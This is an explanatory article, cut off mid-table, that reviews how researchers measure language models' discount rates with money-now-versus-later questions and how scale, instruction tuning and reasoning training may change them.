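# How Language Models' Time Preferences Change with Scale, Instruction Tuning and Reasoning Training

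## What is a time preference, and how is one read off a language model?

A time preference is how much less a chooser values an outcome because it comes later. Economists and psychologists usually measure it by offering people a sum of money now or a larger sum after a wait. In recent years researchers have made the same offers to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model's answers, like a person's, imply a rate at which it discounts the future. This rate is of some practical interest because people ask these systems for advice about saving and spending, and companies now let them carry out long tasks with little supervision. It also interests AI safety researchers because a system that gives weight to the distant future may also pursue long-term goals.

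Economists call any decision of this kind an intertemporal choice. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in their widely cited review *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, apply the term to all tradeoffs between costs and benefits at different times, and they point out that such decisions affect health and happiness as well as wealth. Choices about money are the easiest to score.

### From a choice to a rate

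The simplest test of a time preference is a choice between $100 now and a larger amount later. In *EconEvals* (2025), a set of tests of economic decision-making by language models, the model chooses on behalf of a user who can receive either $100 right now or X dollars after a time T. The model must think the decision through and explain it, and the experimenters vary X and T. Suppose a model takes the $100 whenever the offer for a year later is $109 or less, and waits whenever it is $111 or more. Its indifference point, the later amount at which it switches from the earlier reward to the later one, is then about $110, which implies an interest rate of about 10% a year. *EconEvals* gives a model such a rate only if its choices are consistent enough for a single rate to describe them.

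In *LLM economicus*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) instead fixed the later reward at $1,000. For delays from one month to 50 years, they varied the immediate sum between $0 and $1,000 until they found the one that the model treated as equal, then fitted a curve through those sums. Both procedures yield pairs of amounts, one sooner and one later, between which the chooser has no preference.

The discount factor is the share of its value that a reward keeps after a given delay. If someone values $110 in a year the same as $100 now, their discount factor for one year is 100/110, or about 0.91. The discount rate is how fast value falls with delay, so a lower rate means more patience.

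To get from a few pairs to a general rate, one has to assume a shape for the fall. Exponential discounting assumes that value drops by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time:

V = A·exp(−rt)

Here A is the amount on offer, t is the delay, r is the discount rate and V is what the offer is worth now. Money at compound interest grows along this curve, so economists treat it as the natural benchmark. In the example above, r is the natural logarithm of 1.1, about 0.095 per year.

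Hyperbolic discounting assumes a fall that is steep at first and slow later:

V = A/(1 + kD)

D is the delay, normally in days, and k is the discount rate per day. The psychologist James Mazur proposed this form in 1987. It tends to describe people's choices better than the exponential does, which is why *Neurocognitive function among individuals with problematic social media use* uses it. Because the curve flattens at long delays, it also allows preference reversals, where someone takes the smaller, sooner reward when it is near but the larger, later one when both are far off.

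The two formulas can give the same value at one delay and different values at others. The table below shows the value of a promise of $100 under each, with the rates set so that the two match at 180 days.

| Delay | Exponential, r = 0.0067 per day | Hyperbolic, k = 0.013 per day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $82 | $72 |
| 90 days | $55 | $46 |
| 180 days | $30 | $30 |
| 360 days | $9 | $18 |

For the exponential chooser, each additional 30 days of delay reduces a reward's remaining value by 18%. For the hyperbolic chooser, the first 30 days reduce it by 28%, but the 30 days between day 180 and day 210 reduce it by only about 10%. One question about a single delay therefore cannot show which rule a chooser follows, and a rate estimated at six months may predict choices badly at six years.

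### The Kirby questionnaire

The value k = 0.013 in that table comes from human participants in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (Kirby, Petry and Bickel, 1999). In that study, 56 heroin users and 60 people of similar age who did not use drugs chose between immediate money and money delayed by one week to six months. Each participant had a one-in-six chance of receiving one of the rewards they chose. On average, the heroin users discounted twice as steeply as the controls. The study's 27 questions became the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which psychologists now use widely.

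Each item fixes an immediate amount, a larger delayed amount and a delay. Rearranging the hyperbolic formula gives the rate at which the two would be worth the same:

k = (A/V − 1)/D

One item offers $54 today or $55 in 117 days. The extra dollar is a gain of 1.85%, and dividing that by 117 days gives k = 0.00016, so anyone who waits for the $55 must have a rate below 0.00016. Another item offers $31 today or $85 in 7 days, which gives k = 0.25, so only someone extremely impatient would take the $31.

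beezdiscounting's *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire*, the guide to a statistical package that automates the scoring, sets out the full design. The items sit on nine steps, at k values of roughly 0.00016, 0.0004, 0.001, 0.0025, 0.006, 0.016, 0.041, 0.1 and 0.25. Each step holds three items, with a small, a medium and a large reward. A typical respondent takes the immediate money on the lowest steps, where waiting pays little, and starts to wait somewhere further up. Yeh, Tegge and colleagues (2023), in *Discounting of delayed rewards*, explain how the rate follows: if the answers switch only once, the respondent's k lies between the two items where the switch happens.

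Real answers often switch back and forth. In that case the scorer counts how many of the 27 answers each candidate rate would predict and keeps the rate with the highest count. The share of answers that this rate predicts is the consistency score. It roughly measures coherence, meaning how well one rule accounts for all of a chooser's decisions. Coherence is separate from patience, so a very patient respondent can still answer erratically.

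### What the language models scored

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave the 27 items to four models. Two were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, small models from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download. They have about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The other two were Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which are far larger commercial models. The Qwen models had to reply with one word, "now" or "later". The last column of the table shows the result of applying the hyperbolic formula to each score.

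| Chooser | k per day | Consistency | Present value of $100 due in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% | $69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% | $78 |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% | $78 |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% | $78 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 96% | $30 |
| Heroin users | 0.025 | 94% | $18 |

For a k of 0.0016, the sum is 100/(1 + 0.0016 × 180) = 100/1.288, or about $78. For the human controls, it is 100/(1 + 0.013 × 180) = 100/3.34, or about $30. On this evidence, the models discount the future five to eight times less steeply than people without a drug habit, but slightly less consistently.

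The models look patient mainly because people's k values are so high. A chooser with a k of 0.0016 would want about $158 in a year instead of $100 now. Even the item with the lowest return on the questionnaire, $55 in 117 days instead of $54 today, returns nearly 6% a year, so someone with a savings account at 4% would do better to wait on all 27 items. A chooser with a k of 0.0016 waits on about 18 of them. It would normally take $80 now over $85 in 157 days, giving up a return of more than 14% a year.

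### Can the questionnaire tell the models apart?

It is odd that three such different systems have the same score. They may really discount at the same rate, but the questionnaire may also be too coarse to separate them. The score 0.0016 is the geometric mean of two neighbouring steps, 0.001 and 0.0025, and no items test the values in between. A chooser who values $100 in a year at $73 and another who values it at $52 would both fall in that gap and could give identical answers to all 27 questions. *The Resting-State Neural Network of Delay Discounting*, a brain-imaging study of 310 students, counts only ten k values that the questionnaire can return. Finer scoring adds a few more, but it cannot recover differences that no item tests.

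*Temporal distortion may mediate the association between problematic mobile gaming and delay* describes a 36-item version of the questionnaire, which adds nine items with k values up to 4.0 because very impulsive people exceeded the top of the original scale. The added items do not help here because the models score near the bottom.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran a more thorough test on the two Qwen models. For each of the 27 items, they held the immediate sum and the delay fixed and varied the delayed sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the exact dollar amount at which the model changed its answer. Qwen3-4B had a switching point on 26 items, with a median implied rate of 0.018, which is seven times its questionnaire score and slightly above the figure for the human controls. Qwen3-8B had a switching point on only 8 items, with a median rate of 0.057. The two models score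 similarly on the questionnaire but behave quite differently on this test, and the larger one no longer looks more patient.

Qwen3-8B's 19 missing switching points are harder to interpret. At least eight of them do not indicate impatience, although Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat every missing point as a refusal to wait even for 20 times the money. The model's questionnaire score of 0.0016 with 93% consistency requires it to have chosen "later" on at least 16 items at the ordinary amounts, and at least eight of those items must be among the 19. On these items, either the model was willing to wait whatever the amount, or its answers did not change sensibly with the amount. The study's broader conclusion, that these models lack a stable preference behind their answers, seems better supported than any particular discount rate, although it rests on two models from one family and a single fixed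 answer to each prompt.

### Whose preference is it?

The wording of the prompt also affects the rate. Rios-Sialer and colleagues first told the Qwen models to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. When they changed the description to a long-term heroin user in treatment, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 0.0025 to 0.0041 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.0016 to 0.0025. Both scores increased by a factor of about 1.6, roughly the ratio between the two models' scores under the first description. The study lists the two commercial models only as "Gemini (API)" and "Claude (API)", without version numbers, so it is hard to know how comparable the four models' scores are.

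Other studies frame the choice differently. *EconEvals* has the model choose for a user. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) writes the prompt as a user asking whether to take one sum now or a different sum later, and varies the question over 8 ratios of later to earlier money, 12 delays and 8 stake sizes, for 768 questions per condition. A model might reasonably advise a user to wait but take the money now when playing a character. Rates from studies with different framings are therefore hard to compare, and a trend across models is most informative when all of them answered the same questions in one study.

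The model may also recognise the test. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an exchange in which a chat assistant had just answered a series of questions about 20 cents in four weeks against slightly smaller sums now. When the user asked how it knew what to choose, the assistant replied that the questions were a classic measure of the discount rate, that it had no preferences or use for money, and that its answers were an estimate of what people commonly do. Such explanations are weak evidence about how a model reached its answer, since it composes them afterwards. And if the four models above had simply been imitating the average respondent, they should have scored closer to 0.013. Still, a questionnaire this well known has very likely appeared in their training text, and some of what it measures could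 be familiarity with the literature.

These worries are not wholly new, since human answers don't purely reflect time preference either. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, argue that choices between earlier and later money depend partly on things other than the underlying preference. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between a sum now and a larger one in a year, $500 or $550 in the American version. They found discounting everywhere, and more of it where inflation and inequality were high. Someone who expects prices to double has good reason to take the money now. A language model has no expenses and loses nothing to inflation, so any circumstances that shape its answer come from the prompt or its training.

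### Base models, assistants, reasoning and scale

A language model goes through several stages of training before release, and each could change its answers. A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper, so researchers cannot question it quite as they question an assistant.

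Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example requests paired with good replies, until it reliably responds to what the user wants. Training on human ratings usually follows. People mark the better of two replies, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and developers use reinforcement learning (adjusting a model towards whatever earns a reward) to train the assistant to give replies that people would rate highly. The term instruction tuning often covers both steps, because most published studies compare a base model with a finished assistant, so the effect of the examples can't be separated from that of the ratings.

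Reasoning training also uses reinforcement learning, but it rewards correct answers rather than human approval. Developers give the model problems with checkable solutions, typically in mathematics and programming, and let it write out long working before it answers. Over many rounds, the model learns to use that working to solve more problems. Asking an ordinary assistant to think step by step is a much weaker intervention because it changes only that response, not the model itself.

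The Qwen3 family illustrates these labels. Qwen3-4B-Base is the base model. Qwen3-4B, which answered the questionnaire, is a finished assistant with an optional thinking mode. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version from July 2025, has no thinking mode. Comparing Qwen3-4B's answers with the mode on and off shows the effect of written reasoning, but not the effect of training, which is the same in both cases.

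Scale means a model's size, most directly its number of parameters. Alibaba publishes that number for the Qwen models, but Anthropic and Google do not publish it for Claude or Gemini. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues arranged 30 models by size for a separate experiment on investment choices, they had to use order-of-magnitude guesses for the commercial ones. Other researchers use a stand-in for size, such as accuracy on general knowledge tests. Accuracy is easier to obtain, but it also rises with better data and training, so a trend with accuracy is not strictly a trend with size.

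The claim that models become more patient or more economically rational as they improve can therefore mean several things. Testing it requires four comparisons: larger models against smaller ones, newer models against older ones, chat assistants against the base models they came from, and models with reasoning training against models without it.

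## What would make a model's choices over time consistent or rational?

When people say that a model has become more rational about time, they may mean that it is patient, that its choices are coherent, that it does not reverse its preferences, or that its choices agree with the market interest rate. In the last case, the model waits when the offer pays more than a bank would and takes the money now when the offer pays less.

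A model's choices can be coherent without being sensible. A model that always took the earlier reward would choose $1 today over $1 million tomorrow. That is absurdly impatient but coherent, because a single, enormous discount rate would explain every choice. A model that always waited for the larger reward would also be coherent, with a discount rate of zero. It would turn down $100 today for $101 in 50 years, even though $100 in an account paying 5% a year would grow to more than $1,100 in that time.

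| Chooser | Discount rate | One rule fits? | Free of reversals? | Matches a 5% market rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the earlier reward | Unlimited | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always waits for the larger reward | Zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exponential, 50% a week | Very high | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 per day | High at first, then falling | Yes | No | No |
| Exponential, 5% a year | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
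| Tosses a coin | None | No | No | No |

Economists object to some of the "no" entries in this table more than others. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2021), the philosopher Craig Callender describes the convention that any discount rate is acceptable, however high, and only choices that contradict one another are open to criticism. By that standard, the model that always takes the earlier reward is rational, even though it would give poor advice about a pension. Lower discount rates in newer models would show only that those models were more patient, not that they were more rational.

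### How a preference reversal works

A hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.2 per day who is offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow values tomorrow's $110 at 110/1.2, or $91.67, and so takes the $100. If both rewards are delayed by another 30 days, the $100 is worth 100/(1 + 0.2 × 30), or $14.29, and the $110 is worth 110/(1 + 0.2 × 31), or $15.28, so the chooser prefers to wait for the $110. The two offers are worth $50 each when the $100 is five days away. The chooser therefore plans to wait for the $110 when the $100 is more than five days away, but switches to the $100 when it is closer than that.

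An exponential chooser can't do this. With the smaller reward D days away, it compares

100·exp(−rD) with 110·exp(−r(D + 1))

Both sides contain exp(−rD), so it cancels, leaving a comparison between 100 and 110·exp(−r) that doesn't depend on D. Whatever the value of D, the chooser waits for the $110 if r is below about 0.095 per day and takes the $100 if r is above that.

Paul Samuelson introduced this constant-rate model in 1937. According to Callender, he gave no argument that people ought to follow it, called several of its assumptions arbitrary and denied that it had any bearing on welfare. Strotz (1956) later gave the argument in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He imagined someone who plans how to spend a fixed stock of wealth and then reconsiders the plan as time passes. If the weight they give each future date depends on how far away it is, they will be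 sure to keep to the plan only if they discount at a constant rate. With a constant rate, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a division of spending made in 1956 still looks right in 1957. Strotz added in a footnote that discounting at a constant rate is different from discounting at the market rate of interest.

Someone whose preferences reverse can also lose money to a trader who anticipates the reversal. Suppose the chooser with k = 0.2 holds a promise of $100 in 30 days. Today they would pay 50 cents to exchange it for $110 in 31 days, because the exchange is worth about 99 cents to them. On day 30, the $110 is a day away and worth $91.67 to them, so they would pay $5 to swap it back for $100 immediately. They end up with the original $100, having paid the trader $5.50.

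The guarantee against reversals holds only if the chooser uses one rate for every amount. Many people discount small sums faster than large ones, and an exponential chooser who does so can reverse too. If the $100 loses value at 0.15 per day and the $110 at 0.10, $100 today is worth slightly more than $110 tomorrow ($100 against $99.53), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days ($4.96 against $1.11). *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone* allowed for this in an experiment that measured the discount rates of 107 people and used them to predict where each person would reverse. Neither the hyperbolic nor the exponential model predicted the location well. The hyperbolic model predicted slightly better, while the exponential model generally fit the choices already made more closely. A good fit to one set of answers is therefore weak evidence about whether a chooser will reverse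 on another set.

### When a falling discount rate is reasonable

One ordinary reason to discount is that a promised reward may never arrive. If the risk is the same every day and the chooser knows what it is, the result is exponential discounting. The biologist Peter Sozou considered what happens when the daily risk is constant but unknown. Suppose the chooser's beliefs about that risk follow an exponential distribution with a mean of k per day. The average probability that the reward survives for D days is then

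1/(1 + kD)

This is the hyperbolic formula. A chooser who had no impatience but doubted the payer could give exactly the same answers as the k = 0.2 chooser above. Each additional day of waiting matters less than the one before because a promise that has held for 30 days probably came from a reliable payer. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) similarly show that doubt about whether a promise will be kept can make the discount rate fall as the wait gets longer.

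Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) point out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that Sozou's explanation accounts for a person who, on a single day, answers differently about near and distant rewards, but not for someone who plans to wait and later gives in. If the reward has not vanished as the date approaches, the person who planned to wait should conclude that the risk of losing it is low and become more willing to wait. The term "hyperbolic discounting" covers both patterns, although only the second is a change of mind about the same question.

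A language model that answers each question in a fresh conversation has no earlier plan to abandon, so the questionnaires can only show differences between its answers to different questions. To see a model change its mind, researchers would need to test an agent that remembers its plan and faces the same choice again later.

Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation for changes of mind relies on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. They describe a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. Crows may strip the fruit at any time, and either crop may ripen early. Suppose the raspberries hold 100 calories and should ripen on day 10, while the blackberries hold 130 and should ripen on day 15. Suppose also that crows arrive at a rate of 0.1 per day and that each crop has a 5% chance of ripening on any given day before its expected date. With these illustrative numbers,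 their formula gives the blackberries a value of 58 calories at the start and the raspberries 50, so the bird should watch the blackberries. If neither crop has ripened by the eve of day 10, the raspberries are worth about 100 and the blackberries only 91, so the bird should switch. It preferred the blackberries at first only because they might ripen early, and much of that chance has now gone.

In this setting the reversal is the best policy, and the bird would gain nothing by committing in advance. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals and people urges that suit such conditions but mislead them when rewards arrive on a fixed schedule. A questionnaire that offers $110 in exactly 31 days has a fixed schedule, so their argument doesn't justify a change of mind there. A higher discount rate at short delays might still be reasonable for a model that doubts it will be paid,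 particularly if the prompt doesn't say who is paying.

Choices may also look hyperbolic because the decision is difficult. In the experiments in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, people who are unsure which option is best treat different delays as if they were partly alike, which makes their discounting look hyperbolic and sometimes makes their choices circular. Rubinstein (2003), in *"Economics and Psychology"?*, argues that the kind of evidence used to reject a constant discount rate can reject hyperbolic discounting just as easily, and that people may instead be judging how similar the options look. A model whose answers fit a hyperbola might therefore be weighing risk, struggling with the arithmetic or matching surface features of the prompt.

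### Choices about money and the market interest rate

For money, economists have a stricter benchmark, because people can borrow and save. Someone who can save at 4% and borrow at 8% should choose $110 in a year over $100 today, however impatient they are. If they took the $100 and saved it, they would have only $104 after a year. If they need cash now, they can borrow $100 and repay the $108 they owe out of the $110. Patience should affect the choice only when the offered return falls between the saving rate and the borrowing rate, because then neither saving nor borrowing makes one offer better for everyone.

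This undermines the usual interpretation of the answers. Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018) write in *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?* that if people in an experiment trade against market rates in this way, their choices show only what those rates are, not how they discount. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues write that money experiments directly measure the return a person requires on cash, and that inferring how much less the person values later enjoyment requires further assumptions.

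Choosing according to market interest rates can look like a preference reversal. Suppose a bank pays 2% for the coming year and guarantees 6% for the year after. Because the rate is higher in the second year, a careful saver should prefer $104 in a year to $100 now, but $100 in one year to $104 in two.

The market rate is the right benchmark when a user asks a language model which offer to accept. The model should compare the offers with the rates the user can get, and its own patience is irrelevant. When a prompt asks what the model itself would prefer, the model has no bank account whose rate could serve as a benchmark, so it is more useful to test whether its choices are coherent.

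### Testing for a utility function

Two early studies of language models judged rationality on quite different grounds. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested coherence in a very broad sense. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT, 100 points to divide between two goods at varying prices. In the version about time, the goods were payments today and one month later. The researchers made 100 runs of 25 tasks each, with random prices, and also gave the tasks to 347 people from a representative American sample.

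The score is based on whether any utility function that is smooth enough and always ranks more above less could explain all 25 choices. Suppose a point in one task buys $1 today or 50 cents in a month, and the chooser takes $20 today and $40 in a month. In another task, a point buys 50 cents today or $1 in a month, and the chooser takes $40 today and $20 in a month. In each task, the chooser could have had the other combination for 80 points. Each choice therefore ranks its own combination above the other, and no such utility function allows both. The score is the share of the budget that remains after shrinking it just enough to remove these contradictions, which here is 0.80. A score of 1 means the choices contain no contradictions.

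GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.997 on the time tasks, compared with 0.985 for the human participants, and 89 of its 100 runs contained no contradiction. Simulated choosers that picked at random almost always contradicted themselves, so the test was hard to pass by luck.

A chooser could get a perfect coherence score of 1 by habit, either by always spending 50 points on each date, whatever the prices, or by always putting everything on today. GPT-3.5 Turbo did respond to prices. The preferences that Chen and colleagues fitted to its choices imply that if a point bought $1 today or $2 in a month, the model would spend about 64 of its 100 points on the later payment, taking $36 now and $128 later. That choice is coherent, but the model would do better financially by putting every point on the later payment. It could then borrow $36 now at 2% a month, repay $37 from the $200 it received in a month,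 and keep $163. The people's fitted preferences came much closer to putting everything on the better-paying date, so they scored higher than the model on the market benchmark but lower on coherence.

The high score also depended on how the task was presented. The original prompt gave prices as the number of units one point would buy. When the researchers gave prices as the number of points one unit would cost, which leaves every budget unchanged, the average score on the time tasks fell to 0.884, and 48% of runs scored below 0.9. When they replaced the free division of points with a list of 11 options, the average fell to 0.908. The people's scores fell too, but by less. Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that when a format is unfamiliar, the model falls back on phrases common in its training text, such as an even split. Most later studies of models' time preferences use lists or pairs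 of options, so the 0.997 may be a poor guide to how the model would have done on those.

Every task compared today with the same date a month later, so the study could not test for preference reversals or distinguish exponential from hyperbolic discounting.

### Screening for basic competence

In *LLM economicus*, Ross, Kim and Lo applied a weaker test before fitting any discount curve. A model had to prefer some money to none, however long the wait, and could not value a reward more because the wait was longer. It would fail if it valued $1,000 in 20 years at $50 now but $1,000 in 50 years at $100 now. The researchers asked about 217 combinations of amount and delay, 100 times each, and counted an even split of answers as indifference.

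Six of the nine models failed. Two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, valued some rewards more after a longer wait. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and the two larger Llama 2 models sometimes chose $0 now over a positive sum later. GPT-3.5 Turbo, though perhaps in a different version, had outscored people on the earlier rationality test. The results differ because that test checked whether a utility function could account for how a model divided points between two dates, whereas choosing nothing now over something later is a plain mistake on a simpler question. *EconEvals* reports competency and reliability scores separately from its measures of preference.

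GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed the check that they understood the task. A hyperbolic curve explained 99% of the variation in GPT-4's indifference points and 97% in GPT-4 Turbo's, but only 57% in Gemini's, so Gemini did not follow a single hyperbolic rule despite passing. Ross and colleagues report no comparison with an exponential curve, so the close fits show that the GPT-4 models' answers were coherent, but not that a hyperbola describes them better than an exponential curve would.

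All three models discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment, but the newer models in the questionnaire study discounted less steeply than people. The two studies used very different delays, models and human samples.

Ross and colleagues call the models "much more irrational than rational" about time, but concede that there is no agreed rational rate because the right one depends on interest rates. Comparing models with people doesn't supply one either. At 5% compound interest, $1,000 in 50 years is worth about $87 today. Someone who discounts hyperbolically, also by about 5% over the first year, would value it at $286. Over such long delays, a model that discounts more steeply than people may be closer to the compound-interest value.

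## Do larger models discount the future differently?

The best-known evidence that size changes how language models discount comes from one experiment in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025). It reported that as models become more capable, a hyperbola fits their choices about money better and an exponential curve fits them worse. The paper concludes that larger models give considerable weight to the future. The trend may well be real, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because a model whose choices fit a hyperbola can still discount the future very steeply.

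### The experiment in *Utility Engineering*

The researchers claim more broadly that models' preferences become more coherent with scale. They made models choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, by answering "A" or "B". More capable models contradicted themselves less often. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were circular, meaning the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

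The discounting experiment uses the same format with money. Each model chose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's choices as the later sum grew. The indifference point is the sum on this curve at which the model would wait half the time. Dividing $1,000 by that sum gives the discount factor for that delay, and the factors together show how value falls over five years.

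The researchers then fitted an exponential curve and a hyperbola to the points and compared their mean absolute errors, the average distance between each curve and the points. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the hyperbola fitted closely and the exponential fitted poorly. As models' accuracy rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of academic subjects, the hyperbola's error fell and the exponential's error rose.

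The exponential fitted the more capable models worse, so their discount curves must have changed, possibly by becoming steeper. Less erratic answers alone should have improved both fits. When discounting is mild, the two formulas are almost indistinguishable over five years. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.05 per year values $100 due in five years at $80, and $100 due in two and a half years at $88.89. An exponential that also gives $80 at five years gives $89.44 at two and a half, a difference of 55 cents. With k = 1 per year, the hyperbola gives $17 at five years and $29 at two and a half, while an exponential matched at five years gives $41 at two and a half. A visibly poor exponential fit over five years, like GPT-4o's, therefore suggests fairly steep discounting.

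### Which models had a curve to fit?

Mazeika and colleagues excluded models from the main analysis if their answers did not produce a consistent discount curve. This is reasonable, since fitting a formula to noise is uninformative. But it means the trend describes only the included models, and the excluded ones were probably not a random selection.

An appendix to the paper describes models that always pick "A" or always pick "B", regardless of the order of the options. The paper interprets this as a way of expressing indifference and averages over both orders, which gives a 50–50 split. In the money task, a model that did this would look indifferent between $1,000 now and $500 in five years, and also between $1,000 now and $30,000 next month. Its answers would yield no indifference point and so no discount curve. This behavior becomes rarer as models grow, so the exclusions probably removed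 mostly weaker models.

Some weak models could also pass for the wrong reason. A model that ignored the delay and always picked the larger sum would switch at $1,000 for every delay, giving a flat discount curve that both formulas fit perfectly with a rate of zero. If a few of the weaker models did this, the exponential would seem to fit worse with scale only because the stronger models took the delay into account. The fit errors alone cannot rule this out.

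Other researchers have also had trouble getting sensible curves. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between smaller, sooner and larger, later sums of up to about $85. The chance of waiting should rise with the premium for waiting and fall with the delay. The fitted choices of most models, including several "thinking" variants, did not follow this pattern. *EconEvals* applies a similar filter but also reports a separate reliability score, which shows how much the filter matters.

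### Accuracy as a stand-in for size

The horizontal axis in *Utility Engineering* is MMLU accuracy, which the paper often calls scale, but a model's accuracy doesn't depend only on its size. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), the other main study of this question, lists MMLU scores of 68.9 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, and 68.4 for the newer Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. Llama 3 70B, which is the same size as Llama 2 70B, scores 80.2. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 2 trillion for Llama 2 70B.

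Every model on the main list in *Utility Engineering* is a chat assistant, so changes in how developers tune assistants could be contributing to the trend. The list includes seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and comparing only those models would come much closer to isolating the effect of size.

### Does a hyperbola mean more weight on the future?

Mazeika and colleagues describe the emergence of hyperbolic discounting in larger models as highly significant because this form of discounting "places greater weight on long-term outcomes." The claim has some basis. If a hyperbola and an exponential agree at one year, the hyperbola is higher at every longer delay, and the gap is large after a few decades. The table shows the share of a reward's value that remains under four rules. The first two agree at one year, as do the last two.

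| Rule | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, r = 0.053 per year | 95% | 77% | 59% | 7% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.054 per year | 95% | 79% | 65% | 27% |
| Exponential, r = 0.69 per year | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | Practically 0 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 per year | 50% | 17% | 9% | 2% |

At 50 years, the mild hyperbola leaves 27% of the value, almost four times as much as the exponential that matches it at one year. The steep hyperbola leaves 2%, less than the mild exponential does. How much weight a chooser puts on the distant future depends on the discount rate at least as much as on the shape of the curve, and curve-fitting error doesn't measure the rate.

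The comparison also depends on where the curves meet. If they meet at 50 years instead, with 7% of the value left, the hyperbola has a k of about 0.26 per year. At 10 years it leaves 28% of the value, while the exponential leaves 59%. This hyperbolic chooser gives less weight than the exponential one to outcomes less than 50 years away, and more weight to later ones.

Under the same formula, the heroin users' average k of 0.025 per day makes $100 due in 50 years worth 22 cents now. Three of the four language models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested looked patient on the same questionnaire, but their score of 0.0016 per day makes the same $100 worth only $3.31. These 50-year values are extrapolations, as they would be for *Utility Engineering*, where the longest delay was five years.

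In *LLM economicus*, which tested delays of up to 50 years, GPT-4's choices closely fit a hyperbolic discount curve, but it still discounted the future more steeply than people do.

Supporting the claim about weight on the future would require plotting the fitted discount rates against model size, and there is little evidence on how rates vary with size. Even the order of the two Qwen models depended on which test Rios-Sialer and colleagues used.

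### The $110 tomorrow question

Bini and colleagues, finance economists at Boston University and Cornell, gave twelve language models 16 questions that psychologists and economists had used to document human biases. Six of the questions concern preferences and ten concern beliefs, such as judgements of probability. The models came from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama families, with three from each: a large recent model, a smaller model of about the same generation and an older one. Every model answered every question 100 times, and the researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like (the irrational answer that most people give) or neither.

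One of the six preference questions is about time. The model chooses between $100 today and $110 tomorrow and then, in the same prompt, between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, with an instruction to treat the two choices as separate. This is the textbook test for the preference reversal described earlier, and the human-like answer is to take the $100 today but wait for the $110 in the second choice.

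| Large recent model | Rational | Human-like |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 93% |

Near-unanimity across 100 repetitions of the same question shows that a model's answer to that wording is stable, but not what it would choose with $105 or with a gap of a week.

The reversals are also hard to explain with ordinary hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic chooser takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow only if 110/(1 + k) is less than 100, which requires a k above 0.1 per day. At that rate, $100 due in a year is worth less than $3 today. The Claude model in the questionnaire study had a k of 0.0016, about 60 times lower, which would lead it to wait for the $110 both times. The two studies may have used different versions of Claude, so their results may not contradict each other. Still, a special premium on getting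 money today would explain the reversals better than a hyperbola with such a high k. So would familiarity with the question, which Bini and colleagues took from the widely cited 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue.

GPT-4's perfect score doesn't prove that it discounts exponentially either. A hyperbolic discounter with k below 0.1 per day would also wait for the $110 in both cases and be scored as rational. So GPT-4 could follow a hyperbola closely in *LLM economicus* and still show no reversal here.

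The human-like answer, taking $100 today over $110 tomorrow, is also a poor choice by market interest rates. Waiting one day earns 10%, more than any savings account pays, so an assistant that recommends the $100 is giving bad advice unless the user needs cash that day or doubts that the $110 will arrive.

### Larger models and human-like answers

Bini and colleagues find that, in general, larger and newer models answer preference questions less rationally and belief questions more rationally. The table shows how the chance of each kind of answer changes, in percentage points, controlling for differences between the four model families.

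| Comparison | Preference questions: rational | Preference questions: human-like | Belief questions: rational | Belief questions: human-like |
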